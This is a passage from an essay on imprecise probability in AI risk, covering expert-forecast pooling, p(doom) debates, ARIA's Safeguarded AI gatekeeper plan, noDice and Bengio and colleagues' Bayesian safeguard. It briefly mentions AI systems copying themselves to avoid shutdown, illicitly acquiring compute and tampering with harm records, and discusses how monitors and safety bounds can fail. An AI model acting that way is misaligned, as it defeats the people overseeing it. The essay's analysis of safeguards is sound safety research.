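Lohn next combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes this conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

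| What the remainder means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
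| Evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of more than seven, although the experts named the same percentages. An analyst with only those percentages can't choose between the rows, which is a good argument for Lohn's proposal to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

The figure of 0.042 also implicitly assumes a Bayesian prior of 50%, which makes a forecast of 15% evidence against a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both experts had a prior of 1% and that independent evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%. Combining their evidence by Bayes' rule would then give about 81%. We therefore need to know the experts' priors before combining their forecasts.

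Experts are rarely independent, since they read many of the same papers. *Logarithmic pooling* suits people who interpret the same evidence differently. For two experts with equal weight, it multiplies the square roots of their figures and rescales the results. The last row gives a belief of 0.052, which lies between the experts' discounted figures of 0.045 and 0.06. The rules for independent evidence give a belief higher than both figures. Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange and conflicting results, and that belief and plausibility may be no easier to estimate accurately than probability. The brief recommends them mainly as a clearer way to describe a risk.

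### Rival theories that fit the same evidence

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't find a canonical probability for an event like an AI catastrophe. The risk of an asteroid strike has one, because routine observations of orbits soon correct a bad starting guess.

The essay contrasts two frameworks for thinking about AI. One, based on the warnings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares advanced AI to an incoming asteroid. The other, based on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If both frameworks predict everything observed so far equally well, the evidence does not change the odds between them, and the risk is only partially identified.

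Averaging over many models may not help, because simpler models get more weight, and which models count as simple depends on the framework, just as it depends on the choice of computer in Solomonoff's prior. Suppose one group of models gives a catastrophe a probability of 60% and another gives it 1%. Each framework gives more weight to its own group by some number of bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of that group.

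| Each framework's advantage for its own group | Average under the first framework | Average under the second framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 40% | 21% |
| 3 bits | 53% | 8% |
| 10 bits | 60% | 1% |

The essay adds that new evidence may widen the gap between the frameworks' estimates. Suppose an AI system finds many unknown security flaws. Under the first framework, this may be a sign that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while under the second, the warning may lead to better regulation, which would lower the estimated risk.

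Critics reply with a story about aliens who have never seen a meteor hit their planet, but whose telescopes show one the size of a moon approaching. The aliens can work out the danger from physics. Likewise, the critics say, everyday facts about algorithms, politics and economics provide plenty of evidence about AI. The essay answers that the aliens already agree on how meteors move, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself.

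This answer works only if the frameworks predict the evidence almost equally well. If each of 50 independent results is 10% more probable under one framework than under the other, the results multiply the odds in favor of the first by about 117. Theories about how training shapes an AI's goals should differ by at least that much in the probabilities they assign to some experimental results. But the evidence accumulates this way only if each camp commits to its predictions beforehand, since a flexible enough theory can explain any result afterwards.

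*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely moved either side. This is consistent with the essay's claim but doesn't prove it, because people can also fail to learn from evidence that would persuade an ideal reasoner.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on which way each sign should move their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They asked how estimates would change depending on whether evaluators found, before 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The camps do share some warning signs, but on average participants expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between a typical concerned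 participant and a typical sceptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### Events that nobody can confirm

The essay also objects to forecasts of a "permanent loss of humanity's potential". Such a loss means that after some point humanity never recovers. No finite stretch of history can confirm this, because a recovery might still come later. A program that classifies simulated futures has to give an answer after a finite time, so it will get some of them wrong. The essay argues that removing more of these errors requires ever more detailed rules, which people have to take from their own frameworks because neither computation nor data can supply them.

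This is a serious obstacle to checking a forecast, but an event that nobody can confirm may still have a probability. "From some toss onwards, a fair coin always lands heads" has the same form. No finite number of tosses could confirm it, yet its probability is exactly zero. The essay's argument also doesn't apply to extinction by 2100, because the deadline sets a date for checking the forecast.

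A more basic difficulty with the phrase is that humanity may have no single, definite potential, in which case asking for the probability of losing it is a mistake.

### Counting the ways to survive

People without a trusted model sometimes break the problem into stages and give each one an even chance. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection:

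- Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can detect and disable AI systems that do have such goals.

Destruction requires all four layers to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi points out that people may need well-behaved AI to oversee other AI. If AI has dangerous goals, those methods are no longer available, and the chance that the last layer fails rises above 50%.

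| How we list the ways to survive | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|
| Four layers | 6.25% |
| Oversight split into methods that need well-behaved AI and methods that don't | 9.4% |
| Oversight split again to include a ban on research | 10.4% |
| Four layers plus one for "anything else" | 3.1% |
| Four layers plus four unknown ones | 0.39% |

The principle of indifference again gives different answers for different lists. Grossi first concludes that the risk is significantly higher than 6.25%, but this holds only if we leave out ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Grossi later concludes, more convincingly, that the "anything else" layer is so hard to estimate that we can give only probabilities that depend on it. A credal set makes the lack of information clear. If all we know is that each of the four listed layers has between a 10% and a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones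 have failed, the risk lies between 0.01% and 66%.

Trying to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Suppose a minor disaster leads to a ban, research loses its funding, and AI becomes powerful anyway by improving itself. People would then understand it less and have more trouble overseeing it. A p(doom) reported without stated assumptions about what governments and companies will do therefore combines several different risks.

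### Counting possible goals

Another argument for a high risk is based on counting goals instead of layers. An AI could in principle have any of an enormous number of goals, and very few of them leave room for human wellbeing, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be dangerous. But choosing a goal at random requires a probability measure on the space of goals, and there is no obvious one. As with Bertrand's chords, the probability of danger depends on which measure we choose. We might write goals as computer programs and give shorter ones more weight, or make every setting of a huge neural network equally likely.

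Defenders of counting reply that friendly goals get a tiny share under nearly any measure, unless someone deliberately builds in information that favours them. This reply works if every measure in the credal set gives friendly goals a tiny probability, because then their upper probability is tiny too, and we don't need to know which measure is correct.

However, developers don't choose AI systems at random. Critics compare the argument to counting all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Very few of those animals would have legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs because they are useful. Almost no settings of a neural network's weights give grammatical English, but training reliably produces one that does.

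Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued against treating such counts as evidence of doom, while other critics give them some weight. The counts show that friendly goals are unlikely to arise by accident, so something in training has to select for them strongly. We can learn how well training does this only by studying how it affects the goals of real systems.

### The case for stating one number

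Some critics would prefer that people stop quoting p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no set of past events is clearly the right one to compare with AI. Yudkowsky, who is well known for his own warnings about AI, complains in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that each figure measures one person's confidence, but television viewers who hear "50/50" may take it for an estimate of how often such events happen.

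The main argument for stating a number anyway is that it makes views comparable. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that disagreements are harder to discuss without probabilities to refer to. When two people call a catastrophe "a real possibility", one may mean 0.1% and the other 30%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues, in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, that numbers also let people track how opinions change with new evidence and hold forecasters to account.

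Forecasters are much harder to hold to account for predictions of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Nobody could compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would provide little evidence about which forecaster was better. If one forecaster puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, they give survival probabilities of 0.999 and 0.75, so reaching 2100 safely would multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by only 1.33.

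Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Scoring forecasts like this one can show which forecasters are well calibrated, although the same people may be less accurate about extinction.

People also need some basis for action. In comments on the Cosmos Institute essay, one reader argues that you can assign each side of a 1,500-sided die a probability of 1/1,500 without ever having seen one land. Another reader objects that such a die is almost a ball, so tiny flaws could matter, and gets the reply "Do you have a better guess?" Symmetry supports the guess about the die but not a guess about AI catastrophe. The guess about AI may still be the best that someone can do, but being willing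 to act on it isn't evidence that it is accurate.

Another argument for a single number is that everyone's bets already imply one, but accepting a bet may imply only a lower bound. For example, almost any spectator in a separate reality would accept a bet that wins them $1 billion if humanity survives AI and loses them one cent if it doesn't. Accepting makes sense for any probability of survival above about one in 100 billion.

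### A reporting template

We can state one number and still show how we reached it. The example below uses the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, but we invented the probabilities of rapid progress. For simplicity, we count all progress that isn't rapid as slow.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2100 |
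| Unclear cases | Wars in which leaders relied on AI advice, with a separate estimate if they count |
| Assumed policies | Governments and companies continue roughly as they are |
| Judgements | A risk of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress; a probability of rapid progress between 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Range | 3.6% to 6.8% |
| Best guess | 5.2%, taking the probability of rapid progress as 0.4 |
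| State of the evidence | Separate figures for evidence for, evidence against, ignorance and no definite answer |
| Warning signs | Results that would change the estimate, and in which direction |

If r is the probability of rapid progress, the risk is 2% + 8% × r. This formula gives both the range and the best guess. Readers who disagree with a judgement can replace it and recalculate.

The range also shows when more precision would be useful. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%, it is justified throughout the range, so there is no need to argue about the exact figure. If a measure is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 5%, the decision depends on whether r is above 0.375, and better evidence about the speed of AI progress could settle it.

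## Proving safety bounds for a whole set of models

A safety measure that is worthwhile at every risk in a range can be justified without a best guess. Some researchers want to build guarantees for AI systems in the same way. They describe a set M of probability measures, each of which is one way the system and its surroundings might behave, and prove that

p(harm) ≤ ε for every p in M,

where ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm. This amounts to proving that the upper probability of harm is at most ε. Nobody has to know which measure in M is correct or how likely each one is, but the correct one has to be in M.

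### A system that runs for 100 steps

Suppose that at each step, a system that has worked so far fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is between 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.740 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, so its chance of failing is between about 0.095 and 0.260. It therefore meets a limit of 0.27 under every probability measure that this range allows. Someone who used a best guess of 0.002 per step would get a failure chance of about 0.181 and might promise a limit of 0.20, which the true chance could exceed.

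Without the condition "that has worked so far", 0.003 is only the overall probability of a fault at each step. If faults at different steps can be linked in any way, the upper bound is then 100 × 0.003 = 0.30, by the same reasoning as for the earlier plan with 20 steps.

Suppose the model doesn't cover 5% of starting conditions, perhaps because nobody has studied the system in extreme cold. If we count all of those as failures, the upper bound rises to 0.95 × 0.260 + 0.05, or about 0.297, so the system meets the limit of 0.27 only on the conditions modelled. The engineers could bring the bound back under the limit by extending the model to all but 1.4% of conditions, or by stopping the system after 87 steps. Both remedies assume that starting conditions arise by chance. An opponent who can choose them will always pick one that the model leaves out, which raises the upper bound to 1.

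The figure of 0.003 also needs a source. It might come from 1,000 test steps without a failure, since a system that fails at a rate of 0.003 per step would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. But the test supports the figure only if its steps resemble the ones the system will face in use.

### ARIA's original plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the main attempt to develop guarantees of this kind for AI. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple criticises the usual checks on AI models before release, in which evaluators sample a model's answers to a finite list of questions and "red teams" of skilled users try to provoke unsafe behaviour. These checks can find problems, but finding none provides little evidence about situations that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour that would hold for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting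 conditions.

The plan was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification of what counts as safe. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. A simple program would then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. People would still have to check the model of the world and the specification.

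ARIA's April 2024 call for proposals required safety bounds to hold "for all models in the class" and for all starting conditions. Models had to be able to combine stochasticity, nondeterminism and partiality. ARIA described credal sets as an elegant baseline for stochasticity and nondeterminism, and welcomed work on convex sets of subprobabilities and on lower probabilities. It also named string diagrams, which represent processes as boxes and wires, and Petri nets, which represent processes that run side by side. Another aim was to prove that a simple model covers every behaviour of a more detailed one. A bound proved for the simple model would then also hold for the detailed one, which would save a lot of work.

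An appendix to the 2024 thesis, under the heading "Epistemic conservatism", justifies using sets on the grounds that some spaces have no canonical measure. Dalrymple suggests convex sets of subprobabilities that also contain every subprobability smaller than one of their members. Two groups had independently arrived at nearly the same structure, and one of them (Kosoy and Appel) did so entirely because of AI safety.

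As we saw when combining chance with missing answers, sets like these preserve only upper limits on probability. They can record that a harm listed in the model has a probability of at most 0.26, but not that a controller is certain to respond. If a frozen controller would be dangerous, the model has to list freezing as a harm.

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of this theoretical work and lists 22 theory projects. They include projects led by Sam Staton, Filippo Bonchi, Fabio Zanasi and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research on named choices, convex sets, diagrams and infra-Bayesian learning appears in earlier sections. ARIA's *Funded projects* now marks Kosoy's and Zanasi's projects as closed and Staton's and Bonchi's as active. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024), which acknowledges support from the programme, develops a logic for reasoning about programs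 that mix random and open choices. This logic is a step towards the proofs the programme needs, but it is far from a guarantee for a working AI system. The theory projects were supposed to lead to a single reference definition of the modelling languages, which was still a goal in May 2026.

### The change of direction

The programme has £59 million in total. ARIA planned to give £18 million of it to one organisation to adapt advanced AI models to the gatekeeper's tasks, but stopped the selection in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

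Ammann, the new programme director, wrote version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into mathematical and software tools. It also drops the aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, because timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA adds that events disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI with both good and harmful uses might not be made openly available. ARIA cancelled the next funding round for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

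The mathematical aims are largely unchanged, including the framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann describes progress in scope as moving from deterministic to probabilistic and then to imprecise probabilistic models. However, a list of possible applications has replaced the appendix of theoretical questions.

Cybersecurity avoids some of the hardest problems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A proof about a firewall can leave the attacker's choice of messages open and cover every possible message without assigning probabilities. "Never let an unauthorised message through" is also much easier to define than "cause no harm". But verifying a firewall falls far short of the original goal of limiting what an autonomous AI agent does in the physical world.

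### Calculating the worst case

For the 100-step system, the worst case is obvious: the failure rate is 0.003 at every step. In most programs it isn't, and trying every combination of choices soon becomes impossible. noDice, the language that Gürtler and Kaminski used for the runway example, avoids listing them:

1. It translates the program into two logical formulas, one for the program's output and one for whether the run agrees with the evidence.
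2. It combines them into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that asks for the result of one choice at a time and merges parts that lead to the same results. Runs that contradict the evidence end in "rejected".
3. It turns the diagram into a Markov decision process, a model in which chance settles some steps and a decision-maker settles the others.
4. It finds the greatest probability that the decision-maker can give the event, among runs that aren't rejected.

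The last step is difficult because a choice affects both the event and the evidence. In one of Gürtler and Kaminski's examples, a program tosses a fair coin. After heads, it returns "true" with probability 0.75. After tails, it has an open choice between two options.

| Option after tails | Chance that the run agrees with the evidence | Chance of "true" if it does | Chance of "true" for the whole program |
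|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500/0.750 = 0.667 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.376/0.525 = 0.717 |

Option A looks better after tails, but B is better for the program as a whole. B discards nearly every run where the coin landed tails, so most of the remaining runs are ones where it landed heads.

noDice finds the maximum by bisection, which means testing a guess and then narrowing the range. A guess g is no higher than the true maximum if some option makes

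P("true" and agrees with the evidence) − g × P(agrees with the evidence)

zero or more. For g = 0.70, option B gives about +0.009, so the maximum is at least 0.70. For g = 0.72, A gives −0.040 and B gives about −0.002, so the maximum is below 0.72. A difference like this is easier to work with than a ratio because we can maximise it one choice at a time, working backwards from the end of the program.

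Gürtler and Kaminski compared noDice with Storm, an established program for analysing Markov decision processes. All of the problems below include open choices.

| Problem | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle crossing a runway, with 45 positions | 1.5 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Network for medical diagnosis | 0.3 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Logic puzzle with 40 variables, half of them open | 20 seconds | no answer after 20 minutes |
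| Largest packet-forwarding problem | 67 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Largest contract-signing problem | 234 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

noDice tends to be faster when a problem needs many variables and slower when a few are enough to describe its state. In the logic puzzle, the share of open variables made almost no difference to the total time. These tests measured speed and the size of the models. They didn't test whether any of the models was accurate, which is what a safety guarantee would depend on.

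noDice handles only programs without loops and with finitely many possible values. We could write out the 100 steps of our example one by one, but not the steps of a controller that runs indefinitely. noDice also calculates only maximum probabilities, from which the conjugacy rule gives the minimum ones.

### Getting the bound from data

A noDice user has to supply the set of possible behaviours. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects a set from data instead. The method starts with a list of theories about the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates those probabilities as data comes in. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these could hide a high probability of harm given by a minority of theories, so the method looks for the highest probability of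 harm among the theories that are still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, they rank the theories by current probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, which is its own probability plus those of all theories ranked above it. The figures below are invented.

| Theory | Current probability | Fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
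|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.70/0.70 = 1 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25/0.95 = 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.05/1.00 = 0.05 | 0.40 |

Setting α = 0.10 excludes the third theory and gives a bound on harm of 0.02, while α = 0.04 keeps the theory and gives a bound of 0.40. The ordinary Bayesian average is 0.032. If the limit were 0.05, the action would be within it according to the average and the first bound, but not according to the second.

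Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory has at least a 1 − δ probability of never being dropped. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is then an upper bound at all times. But this can require a very small α. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 0.10 and we want to be 95% sure of the bound, α has to be below 0.005.

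One test of the method used a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. The learner started with 1,024 equally probable descriptions of the rewards, so 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.

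Even a safeguard that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk. At that risk, 25 actions in a row would cause an explosion 93% of the time. Limiting the risk of each action is therefore not enough to limit the risk of the whole run.

Later work has looked for bounds that don't depend on a prior in this way. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the designer supplies a set of possible worlds, and the safeguard accepts an action only if it would be acceptable in every world in the set that fits the current observation. The designer no longer has to choose a prior or α, but a far-fetched world in the set can block an action as easily as a likely one. Bengio and colleagues also left open the problem that a theory of the whole world is too large to work with. The partial hypotheses of Kosoy's infra-Bayesian learners address this problem.

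### When the true system is outside the set

A proof about every model in a set guarantees nothing about a real system outside that set. If the 100-step system actually fails at a rate of 0.01 per step, its chance of failing is 0.63, even if the proof of the 0.260 bound is correct. The method of Bengio and colleagues has the same weakness. If the true theory isn't on the list, more data will favour the listed theories that best predict ordinary observations, and those may be badly wrong about rare disasters.

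Supporters of the approach have several replies. Dalrymple wanted to begin with applications that scientists already understand and can measure well, such as electricity grids, where the main difficulty is the number of components. Both versions of the thesis also include run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming data fit the model. In the 2024 version, the monitor should watch the quantities that the safety proof relies on. If the main controller can no longer be verified as safe, a backup takes over. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. It must also be able to take over in any state that the main controller could reach in the short time before the switch, and keep the system safe.

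Monitoring could bring the upper bound in the 100-step example below the limit of 0.27. Suppose the monitor recognises at least 80% of the uncovered starting conditions in time, and the backup then fails at most 10% of the time. The uncovered conditions then add at most 0.05 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.014 to the chance of failure, so the upper bound falls from 0.297 to 0.261.

This is a good reply if there is evidence for the 80% and the 10%, and if a warning sign appears before the harm does. A monitor that only counts failures is useless if the first failure is the catastrophe, and one that tracks only the quantities in the model may miss a danger the model leaves out.

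### When the set is too wide

Making the set larger helps avoid leaving out the true system, but it also makes the guarantee harder to achieve. If we allow failure rates of up to 0.01 per step, the system can run for only 31 steps before the upper bound on its probability of failure passes 0.27. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* includes a proof that adding possible worlds can never make a safeguard accept more actions and may make it accept fewer, so with a large enough set the safeguard could reject every useful action.

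A rejected action isn't necessarily unsafe, since the same observation may fit both safe and unsafe worlds. Suppose a pump is safe to start only when a valve is open, and the safeguard can't detect whether the valve is open. The safeguard then has to reject the action every time. A sensor on the valve would let it accept the action whenever the valve is open, without removing any possibility from the original set. Better measurements can therefore reduce the number of rejections without weakening the guarantee.

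Dalrymple also suggests verifying actions while the system is running, so that the proof has to cover only the current situation instead of every possible one. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem and suggest letting the AI learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

None of this helps if refusing to act is also dangerous, as it is for an aircraft's controller. If every option exceeds the limit under some model, the guarantee gives no basis for choosing among them, so we also need a decision rule. The 2024 thesis refers to Halpern and Leung's weighted-regret rule for this kind of purpose.

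### Defining the harm

A limit on the probability of harm also needs a definition of harm. Both versions of the thesis compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose two patients in a hundred would die without an AI system. With it, only one dies, but that patient would otherwise have lived. Dalrymple's example specification would still count this death as a harm, because the specification covers people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

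Mathematics can't determine whether the lives saved make up for the new death. ARIA has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could agree on such questions. Ammann accepts that as computers do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases in them. Such tools would make mistakes easier to find, but a correct proof could still rest on a wrong definition.

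Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping several interpretations of harm among the theories. The safeguard can then reject an action if it is too dangerous under any plausible interpretation. This is a reasonable way to handle vague instructions, though it makes the safeguard more cautious.

The safeguard may also help when an AI system can tamper with the evidence. "Harm happened" and "someone recorded a harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. An AI that learned only the second meaning might treat hiding an injury as preventing it. If α is small enough, the safeguard probably keeps both meanings, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering itself counts as a harm under the theory behind the first meaning. But someone has to include that theory at the start and give it enough prior probability.
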